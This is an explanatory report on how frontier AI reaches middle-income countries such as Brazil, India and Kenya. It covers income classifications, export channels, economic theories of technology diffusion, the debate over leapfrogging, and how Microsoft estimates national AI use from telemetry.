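# How frontier AI spreads to middle-income countries

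## What it means for frontier AI to reach a middle-income country

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, together with the computing power needed to train and run them. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build these models. People elsewhere get them from abroad by paying for an online service, downloading a model to run themselves, buying the chips, or relying on a government to do one of these things for them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and productive use. Middle-income countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and Kazakhstan matter a great deal to the diffusion of frontier AI because most of the world's people live in such countries, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*

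A model that led the field two years ago no longer counts as frontier AI, so a country can get better AI every year and still stay as far behind the leaders as before. The usual measure of that distance is the adoption lag, which is the time between a leading country and a following one getting a technology or reaching the same level of use.

### Which countries are middle-income

Every July the World Bank sorts countries by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by the population. The Bank converts this figure to dollars using its "Atlas method", which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country currently counts as lower-middle-income if its GNI per person in 2025 was between $1,176 and $4,635, and as upper-middle-income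 if it was between $4,636 and $14,375. The top of the middle-income range is about twelve times the bottom.

| Country | Group | Income per person, 2025 (US$) | Population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Upper-middle | 13,740 | 21 million |
| Mexico | Upper-middle | 13,730 | 132 million |
| Malaysia | Upper-middle | 12,380 | 36 million |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 10,550 | 213 million |
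| Indonesia | Upper-middle | 5,120 | 286 million |
| Viet Nam | Upper-middle | 4,970 | 102 million |
| Philippines | Upper-middle | 4,850 | 117 million |
| India | Lower-middle | 2,760 | 1.46 billion |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | 2,200 | 58 million |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 1,360 | 238 million |

China, at $14,230, is also upper-middle-income. It builds frontier models and sells AI to many of the countries in the table, so any statistic for "upper-middle-income countries" combines one very large supplier with its customers. Singapore ($81,760), Qatar ($74,330) and the United Arab Emirates (about $51,550) also import much of their AI, but they are high-income countries and can afford purchases that Kenya cannot.

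A country's income group depends partly on how its income is measured. In July 2026 Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group, and Togo moved from low to lower-middle income. Some of these moves reflected economic growth. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan moved up because revised national accounts showed its economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated, and Togo mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. Türkiye and Argentina have measured incomes above the high-income line, but the Bank keeps them in the upper-middle group because persistent high inflation distorts the measure. Measured AI use by income group can therefore change from one year to the next even when nobody's use has changed.

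Income per person is also a poor guide to the size of a market. India's average income is low, but its total national income in 2024 was $3.84 trillion, above the United Kingdom's $3.42 trillion, according to NationStat's *GNI, Atlas method (current US$)*, a copy of World Bank data. Brazil's total ($2.11 trillion) was larger than South Korea's, and Indonesia's ($1.39 trillion) was larger than that of the Netherlands, a mid-sized market with a high average income. Kazakhstan is near the top of the middle-income range, but its market is small.

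The distinction matters because a company deciding whether to open an office or translate its product looks at total spending, while a buyer looks at their own pay. A service priced at $20 a month, for example, costs $240 a year, which is about 0.4% of average income in the United Kingdom, 2.3% in Brazil and almost 9% in India. A product can therefore reach India early and still be too expensive for most Indians. Incomes also vary around these averages, so a lower-middle-income country can have a city full of professionals who can easily afford the service.

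### What a country can own, rent or lack

AI comes in layers, each dependent on the one below. The bottom layer is chips, specialised processors that perform the enormous number of calculations AI requires. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and network links. Chips and data centres together provide compute, the processing capacity for training and running models. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer has adjusted by training on data. Applications are the programs people use, such as a chat window, a tutoring app or a tool that fills in a tax form.

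Few countries make advanced AI chips, and China is the only middle-income country that both designs and manufactures them on a large scale. Other middle-income countries can buy chips, if the exporting government permits it, or rent time on chips in other countries.

The position on data centres is more mixed. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) counted co-location capacity, which is data-centre space rented out to several customers. As of June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of it, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. These shares predate the World Bank's latest income reclassification, before which Viet Nam and the Philippines were in the lower-middle group. Co-location figures also leave out the sites that the biggest cloud companies build for their own use, and they cover ordinary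 servers as well as AI chips. They show roughly where data centres are, but not who controls the machines inside. A foreign company can own a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use it to serve customers in other countries.

The production of AI models is even more concentrated. High-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, produced 87% of notable AI models by the World Bank's count. Because the upper-middle-income group includes China, little of the remainder is likely to come from Brazil or Kenya. A country without its own frontier model can still rent access to a foreign one. Its firms and agencies can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

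Local firms have the best chance at the application layer. Someone in Nairobi knows more than someone in San Francisco about how a Kenyan clinic keeps its records, and the World Bank argues that open-source technology lets developers adapt existing tools to local conditions without rebuilding the underlying technology. Money is the constraint, because high-income countries have 86% of AI start-ups and receive 91% of the venture capital. Skilled people are somewhat less concentrated, with one in five generative AI job vacancies in middle-income countries.

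Owning one layer does not protect against losing another. A Brazilian company may own all of its application's code, but the application could still stop working if it depends on a foreign model and the supplier closes the account.

### Five channels

A channel is a route by which AI enters a country. The most familiar of the five channels is commercial sale, in which a developer or cloud company sells access over the internet, by subscription or by the request. The user or an employer pays. The company can cut off a customer or withdraw from a country, and its home government may be able to force it to do either.

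The developer of an open-weight model gives it away, and the user pays for the machines, electricity and engineers needed to run it. Nobody can recall a copy once the user has downloaded it, but the developer can stop publishing newer versions, and the copy then slowly falls behind the frontier.

Chip export puts the hardware itself in the country. A chip company or server maker sells to a data-centre operator, a telecoms firm or a government, and the buyer pays most of the cost up front. The US government decides through export licences which buyers qualify for the most advanced American chips. It has more power over future shipments than over chips already delivered.

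Agreements between governments can cover permission to buy chips, promises of investment, shared research and sometimes a complete system. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), made it US policy to have American AI technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. It does this through full-stack packages, which are export offers that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Either government can let an agreement lapse. Payment may come from either government, a development lender or private companies, and some agreements leave this open.

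The fifth channel is state purchase, in which a ministry, school system or public health service buys AI, usually by tender, from a domestic or foreign supplier. Access can end if the supplier stops providing it, the budget runs out or a new minister cancels the contract.

The channels overlap. An agreement between two governments may allow chips to be exported, the chips may go into a data centre, and a ministry may then rent part of it. Anyone who adds up announcements from all three stages will count the same machines three times.

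US documents about such deals have recently begun to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to make this change. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026), the change applies to new official documents other than statutes, and existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a US export document covers an ordinary chatbot and does not refer to the older idea of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. That could change, since the order also calls for the president's science adviser to draft a new statutory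 definition.

For now, both terms are in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State Department's webpage on Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, describes the project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The scheme that grew out of the 2025 order is now called the American SI Exports Program.

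### Four things people mean by diffusion

Saying that AI "has reached" a country could mean that people there can get it (availability), that some of them use it (use), that they use it a great deal (intensity of use), or that it has made them more productive (productive effect). These can come years apart.

Suppose a public hospital in Brazil wants help with discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward. It could subscribe to a foreign model, run an open-weight model on its own server, or wait for a system from the health ministry.

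A foreign company's model becomes available in Brazil on the day the company begins to accept Brazilian customers, but a hospital there may not be able to use it yet. The hospital's lawyers have to settle whether patient records can leave the country, its finance office has to be able to pay an invoice in dollars, and the model has to handle Portuguese clinical shorthand. The hospital can use an open-weight model as soon as the developer publishes the file, provided it has a suitable server and someone to maintain it. If the system comes from a government ministry, the hospital has little control over when it arrives.

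Use starts when somebody logs in. If eleven of the hospital's 400 doctors try the tool in March, the hospital will answer yes to a survey question about whether it uses AI. Intensity of use is how much a technology is used, and for what, once it has arrived. Here it would include how many of the month's 2,000 summaries the model drafts, and whether doctors also use it for harder work such as checking for dangerous drug combinations. A count of users doesn't distinguish a doctor who drafts every letter with the model from one who tried it once.

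Productive effect is harder to establish. The hospital would want to know whether doctors finish earlier, whether patients go home with fewer prescription errors, or whether the ward treats more people for the same money. Heavy use does not prove any of this, because doctors may spend the time they save on correcting the drafts. A before-and-after comparison may also mislead if the hospital hired more staff that year. The best test would compare wards that received the tool with similar wards that did not.

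Countries can also benefit from AI that isn't at the frontier. The World Bank reports gains from what it calls "small AI", lightweight tools that run on everyday devices. Its examples include software that helps doctors analyse health data. A hospital could benefit from such a tool without using a frontier model, and access to even the best model doesn't guarantee a benefit.

The World Bank reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's global traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. That is a lot of use for countries that build so little of the technology, but they have roughly three-quarters of the world's people, so their use per person was still well below the world average. This is partly because only 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones. The traffic share also doesn't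 show what people did with the answers.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The evidence of the Brazilian hospital's AI use would depend on which option it chose. A subscription would appear in the foreign company's usage logs, which can show how many people in a country use a product and for what kinds of task. An open-weight model on the hospital's own server would not appear in those logs. Download counts and reports of actual deployments are the main way to find out whether anyone uses such models, though a downloaded model may never be used. The ministry's system would appear in procurement records, which can show what a state bought, from whom and at what price, but seldom whether the staff ever used it.

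Other evidence concerns the conditions around the hospital. Sellers' terms of service show who may buy, and their prices can be compared with local incomes. Export rules show where advanced chips may go, and counts of data centres indicate where they have ended up. Government agreements record promises, which are evidence of supply only if later construction and deliveries are confirmed. The history of earlier technologies, from electricity to the mobile phone, suggests how long such lags have lasted and whether they have been getting shorter.

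Researchers would need surveys and field experiments to tell whether any of this helped the hospital. Surveys can show which people and firms in a country adopt AI. Experiments that give a tool to some people and withhold it from others can isolate its effect on productivity. The results generally cover one group of workers in one place, using a model that newer ones have surpassed by the time the results come out.

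## Theories of technology diffusion and the historical record

The economic study of diffusion goes back to 1957, when Zvi Griliches measured how quickly American farmers took up hybrid corn. The new seed's share of corn land rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a limit. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) treat this work as the field's starting point in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Much of the later theory begins with the same curve.

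### The S-shaped curve

The standard formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, and K is the ceiling that this share approaches. The midpoint, t0, is the time when adoption reaches half of K and is growing fastest. The rate r sets how fast adoption spreads. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so with r = 0.5 it takes just under nine. The term exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

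Economists have several explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so adoption grows slowly when there are few users to learn from and again when few non-users remain. "Rank" models attribute the curve to differences between firms. A large firm with skilled staff may gain from a new machine straight away, while smaller firms wait until it gets cheaper or better. Demonstration projects help if people lack information, but they do little for a firm that knows about the machine and can't use it profitably.

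The curve also gives the adoption lag a precise meaning. Solving the formula for time gives the date at which a country reaches a chosen level of adoption, s:

t(s) = t0 + (1/r) × ln(s / (K − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lag at that level is the follower's date minus the leader's. If both countries have the same ceiling and speed, the logarithms cancel out and the lag is simply the difference between their midpoints, at every level of adoption. If the follower has a lower ceiling, the lag grows as adoption rises.

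Suppose a leading country has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint in year 10. Two followers have a midpoint in year 15, one with a ceiling of 80% and the other with a ceiling of 50%. All three have r = 0.5.

| Share of potential users | Leader reaches it in | Follower with 80% ceiling | Follower with 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 4.6 | Year 9.6 (lag 5.0 years) | Year 10.6 (lag 6.0 years) |
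| 20% | Year 7.8 | Year 12.8 (lag 5.0 years) | Year 14.2 (lag 6.4 years) |
| 40% | Year 10.0 | Year 15.0 (lag 5.0 years) | Year 17.8 (lag 7.8 years) |
| 60% | Year 12.2 | Year 17.2 (lag 5.0 years) | Never |

At 5% adoption the two followers are only a year apart, and nobody could tell from the early data which of them would stop at 50%. At low levels the logistic curve is almost exponential, so a late start with a high ceiling and an earlier start with a low one produce nearly the same numbers. Forecasts based on the first few years of AI use have the same problem.

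### Faster arrival, lighter use

The curve above tracks how many adopt a technology but not how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measured how much countries used each technology and found that the logistic curve no longer fitted. Use of a typical technology also varied about five times as much across countries as income per person did.

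Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated arrival dates for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. They measured each country's lag from the invention, so the delay between a leading country and a following one is the difference between their lags.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) is the fullest study of both arrival and use. It covers 25 technologies, from the spinning spindles of 1779 to the internet, using records from 139 countries. The records show either how many machines were in use, such as computers, or how much was produced with them, such as tons of steel from electric furnaces.

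Comin and Mestieri's method relies on each technology's curve in these records having much the same shape everywhere, but sitting further to the right in countries that adopted late and lower down in countries that use the technology less. They estimated the shape mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and France, where the records are longest. For every other country they measured how far the curve had moved sideways, which gives the adoption lag, and how far it had moved down, which gives the intensity of use. Growth slows most sharply soon after a technology arrives, so they could estimate the arrival date from the bend in the curve even if the records began later. The intensity measure adjusts for income, so a low score reflects more than low income.

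Lags from invention averaged 42 years and ranged from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. Average intensity of use was 47% of the Western level, where "Western" means Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. These averages hide two opposite trends, which are clearest in the lines Comin and Mestieri fitted to their estimates. The table gives values from those lines for technologies invented in three different years.

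| Year of invention | Lag from invention, Western countries | Lag from invention, other countries | Difference | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years | 26% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as richer ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model to estimate their effect on incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The model reproduced about three-quarters of this widening. Late arrival accounted for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and lighter use accounted for it in the twentieth.

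Both trends kept the same direction in a series of checks, including one that let the shape of the curve vary by country. But the estimates are less exact than they look. Comin and Mestieri excluded about a third of their country-technology pairs because the estimated lags were imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before it was invented. Their "other countries" group includes now-rich countries such as South Korea and Singapore alongside India and Mali, so the figures do not describe middle-income countries in particular.

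Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found similar averages, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity in developing economies of 53% of the advanced level. But the gap in intensity seemed to have disappeared for mobile networks, where developing economies reached 110% of the advanced level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) uses these estimates to claim that the gap is now narrowing after a long period of widening.

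That conclusion is premature. The new evidence shows that networks have spread widely, but it counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 60% of people live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it, according to *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, an essay from the blog Under Development. For mobile phones and the internet, which are separate entries in the same dataset, Fink and colleagues put average intensity at only about 43% and 44% of the advanced level.

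### Using a technology and owning it

*The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2016) conjectures that differences in technological knowledge explain why the gap in technology use between rich and poor countries has widened, even though poor countries now receive new technologies sooner than they used to. People learn to use a new machine partly by having used the one before it, and schools teach the skills that local industry already needs. Each technology a country adopts therefore makes the next one easier to use, and early adopters pull further ahead when new technologies arrive faster. Comin prefers this explanation to climate or political institutions, which cannot easily explain a widening gap because climate has hardly changed in two centuries and institutions in rich and poor countries have become more alike.

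Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also puts skills at the centre, but he studies competition between great powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. Ding argues that the larger gains from such technologies come later, as ordinary firms across the economy adopt them, and go to the country that spreads them most widely. A familiar theory holds instead that countries rise by inventing these technologies first and dominating the new industries that result. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through many American industries, and to a broad supply of mechanical engineers who could make it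 work.

If this is right, a middle-income country could gain a great deal from AI it did not build, as long as it trains enough people to apply it. But Ding's cases are countries that were already near the technological frontier, so they are better evidence of what separated the leaders from one another than of whether a late adopter can catch up.

*Under Development* takes nearly the opposite view, that the gains from using AI are small compared with the gains from owning a frontier model. It points out that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI and own all fifty of the top-ranked models, so other countries will have to pay them for access. But the two arguments concern different gains, since the owner profits from selling access and the user gains whatever the model is worth to them above its price. If competition keeps prices low, a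 Brazilian manufacturer could gain more from AI than it pays its foreign supplier. Ownership would matter much more if one or two suppliers could charge each customer nearly as much as the model is worth to them.

### Pathways for AI and barriers along them

Comin's theory suggests looking at how knowledge moves between countries. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, proposes three pathways, which work at different speeds:

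- **Global value chains** are production processes that cross several borders. A factory that assembles electronics from imported parts meets new techniques through its suppliers and comes under pressure from foreign competitors to adopt them. Andersson Lipcsey expects this to be the slowest pathway.
- **Research collaboration** brings knowledge in through papers that local scientists write with foreign colleagues. It works over the medium term, because findings take time to move from universities into firms.
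- **Knowledge transfer between firms** is the quickest, because the people exchanging know-how can put it to use immediately.

Andersson Lipcsey measured each pathway in sixteen countries then classed as lower-middle-income, including Indonesia, Viet Nam, the Philippines, Egypt and Nigeria. The study excluded India because it was itself a major AI innovator. It used three measures: the foreign content of exports, the number of AI papers per million people, and AI questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's queries.

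China was the more important trading partner. In 2020, Chinese inputs made up 15.3% of the value of Viet Nam's exports, and American inputs made up 2.7%. The United States had a small lead in joint research and a very large lead in programming help. Americans answered about 17% of the sixteen countries' AI questions on a programming help website, while people in China answered about 1%. Part of that difference reflects language and the website's limited popularity in China.

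Between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, AI papers per person grew by an average of 60% in the sixteen countries and 25% in four richer ones (Sweden, the United Kingdom, France and Hungary). Faster growth did not always narrow the absolute gap. Egypt more than doubled its output, from about 33 papers per million people to 71, while the United Kingdom's rose by only 26%, from about 620 to 781. The gap between the two countries therefore widened from about 587 papers per million people to 710.

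These measures are also only distant proxies for AI use. The export figures cover every industry, and a Stack Overflow question about a small hobby project counts as much as one about a frontier model. The framework leaves out the simplest route, in which someone pays for an AI service and starts using it, but it is useful for showing where a country might get the know-how to use AI well. Andersson Lipcsey does not assume that faster diffusion is always better, because sudden automation could put people out of work in countries that cannot afford to retrain them.

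All three pathways depend on open borders. In *AI in a Fragmenting World*, Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026) conclude that splitting the world economy into rival blocs slows the diffusion of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, dividing up digital services and reducing cross-border investment and collaboration. The harm is uneven, and a country that keeps its links with several technology hubs can become a "connector" that picks up trade and investment no longer flowing directly between the blocs. Such a country could even end up better off than it would have been without fragmentation.

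Eichengreen and colleagues apply this idea to the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. They argue that, besides connections, these economies would need lower trade costs for AI-related goods and more local capacity to use them. The strategy also requires each bloc to keep tolerating a connector's dealings with the other.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have modelled the possible effects of unequal preparation for AI. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled countries that differ in their exposure to AI, readiness to adopt it and access to data and technology, and found that AI increases income inequality between them. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) used a model of Asian economies and found that late adopters wait longer for productivity gains and face a rising cost of capital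 in the meantime. The divergence in their model is temporary but can last a long time.

### The cost of arriving ten years late

The most dramatic estimate of what a delay could cost comes from a philanthropic funder, in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Its model treats the economy as a set of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do:

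Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is total output, L is labour, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. K here is capital, the stock of machines, rather than the ceiling of the logistic curve. Growth speeds up as f rises, because output then depends more on machines, which an economy can keep adding, and less on workers, whose number is limited.

The central scenario needs several further assumptions:

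- The leading economies go from today's level of automation to full automation in 15 years, along an S-shaped curve. This includes physical work such as cooking and construction.
- A fully automated economy grows by 18% a year.
- Developing countries follow exactly the same curve 10 years later.

The result covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income today is $4,200. After 25 years, their average incomes would be "about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag", or about 80% lower. The comparison is with a hypothetical world in which these countries adopt AI immediately, so it does not mean that people would be poorer than they are now. Most of the difference comes from compound growth. Ten years of growth at 18% a year multiplies income by about 5.2, and a country that starts ten years late misses roughly that much growth. Coefficient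 Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's annual output.

Coefficient Giving's argument therefore depends on the growth rate and the lag, and its growth rate is far above most forecasts. AI experts expected growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050 under a rapid-progress scenario that Coefficient Giving cites, and an IMF scenario of high adoption in sub-Saharan Africa adds only about 4% to output over a decade. Coefficient Giving replies that those forecasts do not assume full automation, but concedes that its argument matters much less if machines cannot take over physical work.

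In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which happens later where wages are low and machines are expensive to finance and run. The resulting lag equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to offset the poorer country's disadvantage. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages there, and their cost halves every three years, the country needs about 3.3 halvings, or about ten years.

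The historical support for a ten-year lag is weaker. Coefficient Giving cites Comin and Mestieri as showing that poor countries got the internet about six years later than rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. Those numbers match the gap between the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of countries in Comin and Mestieri's estimates. The fitted gap between Western and other countries, for technologies of that period, is nearer four years. Coefficient Giving chose a longer lag because how intensively a technology is used matters more for production than when it first arrives.

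That is a fair reason, but using a technology less intensively is different from getting it later. A country on a lower curve may never reach the leader's level, whereas in the model Mali eventually becomes as automated as the United States. Rasmus Andersen made a similar objection in commenting on a draft, noting that many countries have still not fully electrified. Coefficient Giving accepts that a lower ceiling may be more realistic and says that it would strengthen the case for concern. It would also change the remedy, since bringing AI in sooner does little for a country whose firms cannot make full use of it.

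### Whether poorer countries can skip stages

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one. The standard example is the mobile phone. Landlines served under 2% of adults across much of sub-Saharan Africa, but mobile networks reached half of the adult population in about twenty years, according to Under Development. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households, even though many people had never had a bank account.

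WIPO sees similar opportunities in AI. A technology spreads quickly when it can use existing infrastructure, and a chatbot needs only a device and an internet connection. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, whereas the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world. Followers have sometimes moved faster than leaders in other fields too. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but about five in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler.

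*Under Development* accepts the account of how mobile phones spread but argues that it fits AI poorly, because AI needs other things that many countries lack, including data. In a South African screening study, a tuberculosis model that had worked elsewhere flagged only about 25% of the abnormal X-rays. The developers of a skin-disease app reported accuracy of roughly 70%, but when researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time. Hospitals often cannot supply better data. In a 2024 survey, only 5% of doctors in Bangladesh kept digital patient records.

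The essay's evidence on skills and organisation comes from a randomised experiment with Indian textile firms. Free, hands-on management consulting raised productivity by 17%, yet most firms had never adopted the recommended practices on their own, even though they were freely available. People learn good management largely by doing it, so a written recommendation may not be enough. Often the obstacle is something other than skills or organisation. For example, a model that detects breast cancer early cannot save a patient who has no access to chemotherapy.

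Some of this evidence applies only weakly to middle-income countries. According to the essay, 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, where AI is currently less useful, but a far larger share of workers in Malaysia and Brazil are in offices and factories. The medical results concern specialised models, and a newer or locally trained one might do much better. The essay's points about organisation are more likely to apply, since a company with good internet and a capable model can still be badly run.

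Supporters of leapfrogging argue that AI may itself supply the missing skills. Comin considers leapfrogging rare because firms need experience with older technologies to find a use for new ones. But AI, unlike a tractor, can explain how to use it and answer questions about other technologies. Coefficient Giving suggests that a Nigerian chemical plant short of chemical engineers could turn to an AI model instead. It sees this as a reason for hope, though not enough to overcome high machine costs and missing infrastructure. How much AI helps depends largely on how much of the missing knowledge can be written down, because AI is likely to be better at explaining a chemical process than at persuading a factory's managers to reorganise shifts.

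### Which premises evidence can test

Several of these disagreements come down to claims that researchers can check, through measured adoption, prices and field experiments.

| Premise | Where it matters | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives almost everywhere at once | WIPO's case for catching up | Long delays before suppliers serve some countries, or before people there start to use AI |
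| Use stays lighter after arrival | Comin and Mestieri's historical pattern | Poorer countries matching richer ones in use per person, including for demanding work |
| Followers repeat the leader's curve a fixed number of years later | Coefficient Giving's model | Adoption that levels off at a lower ceiling |
| Users keep much of the value of AI | Ding's emphasis on diffusion over invention | Suppliers raising prices until they absorb most of the productivity gain |
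| Missing local data makes AI unreliable | Under Development's case against leapfrogging | General models that work equally well with local languages and patients |
| AI can replace scarce know-how | The reply to Comin | Experiments in which inexperienced firms get access to AI and perform no better |
| Connectors gain from fragmentation | Eichengreen and colleagues' model | Countries with links to several hubs receiving no more investment or technology than similar countries tied to one |

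The premise about ceilings will take the longest to test, because a ceiling becomes visible only once growth starts to slow. Coefficient Giving's growth rate cannot yet be tested directly, because no economy has automated nearly all its work. Researchers can still check the steps that would have to come first, such as whether robots are becoming cheap enough to replace workers who earn $2,000 a year.

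## What usage logs show about adoption across countries

When somebody in Jakarta asks a chatbot a question, the company behind the chatbot can log it, and so can the maker of the computer's operating system. Web-analytics firms estimate visits to the same site from their own samples. Unlike surveys, these records do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But each company sees only part of the market and has to estimate the rest.

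Microsoft publishes the estimate of AI adoption with the widest coverage, 147 economies. It starts from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to the company.

### From Windows computers to a national figure

Microsoft calls its measure AI User Share. It is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

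AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a PC or tablet) × (mobile scaling factor)

In practice the calculation has five steps. The numbers below are for an imaginary country with few computers and many phones.

1. Microsoft takes the people with at least 90 minutes of recorded computer use in a month and works out how many of them visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. In the imaginary country, 28% did.
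2. Many people refuse to share telemetry. If a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends its result with the world result, which gets more weight the fewer people opt in. Suppose the opt-in rate is half the world average and the world result is 20%. The two then count equally, and 28% becomes 24%.
3. Microsoft estimates how many PCs and tablets there are per working-age person and converts this into a scaling factor between 0.1 and 1. Here the factor is 0.25, so 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer (24% × 0.25).
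4. To estimate use on phones, Microsoft multiplies that 6% by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. A ratio of 2 gives 12%.
5. Finally, Microsoft adds the two shares and subtracts an estimate of the people who use AI on both devices: 6% + 12% − (6% × 12%) = 17.3%.

The scaling factor in step 3 comes from this formula:

Scaling factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (D − Dmin) / (D90 − Dmin)

D is the country's number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, Dmin is the lowest value in any country, and D90 is the 90th percentile across countries. If Dmin is 0.05 and D90 is 0.95, a country with 20 devices per 100 working-age people gets a factor of 0.25, and the country with the fewest, 5 per 100, gets 0.1. Microsoft added the floor of 0.1 because countries with very few computers would otherwise get implausibly low results.

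Only the first step uses observed AI use, all of it by people on Windows. The result also does not measure how much people use AI, because the 90-minute rule applies to time on the computer, not time spent with AI.

### Phones, Chinese apps and regional averages

Microsoft's method is weakest in countries where most people go online by phone. It assumes that the split between phones and computers is the same for AI as for the web in general, and that people behave similarly on both. But someone with a PC in Nairobi is more likely than average to be a student or an office worker, and may use AI far more than a neighbour who has only a phone, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the use of an assistant inside a messaging app, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, is unlikely to show up as a visit to an AI site on a PC.

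Step 5 assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues concede that this probably causes a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If everyone in the imaginary country who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true share would be 12%, not 17.3%.

If a country's mobile-to-desktop ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. Suppose that average is 1. A country with a desktop share of 6% and a ratio of 1.7 keeps its own ratio and gets a total of 15.6%. A neighbour with the same desktop share and a ratio of 2 is given the regional ratio and gets only 11.6%, even though its people rely more on their phones.

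Coverage of Chinese apps is also incomplete. The 19 services include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao or Kimi, two popular chatbots. Telemetry is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and Chinese AI is widely used in some of these places. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimated that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

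Microsoft's figures for China are hard to reconcile. Misra and colleagues reported that China's user share more than doubled to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, and that the growth seemed to last. Microsoft's later country table lists China's share as only 16.4% in early 2026.

An error in Microsoft's estimate for China would also skew its average for the Global South. Microsoft's averages imply that the Global North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people, so China must be counted in the South. That makes China nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population. If the share of China's working-age people who use AI were ten points higher than Microsoft estimates, the South's average would rise by more than two points.

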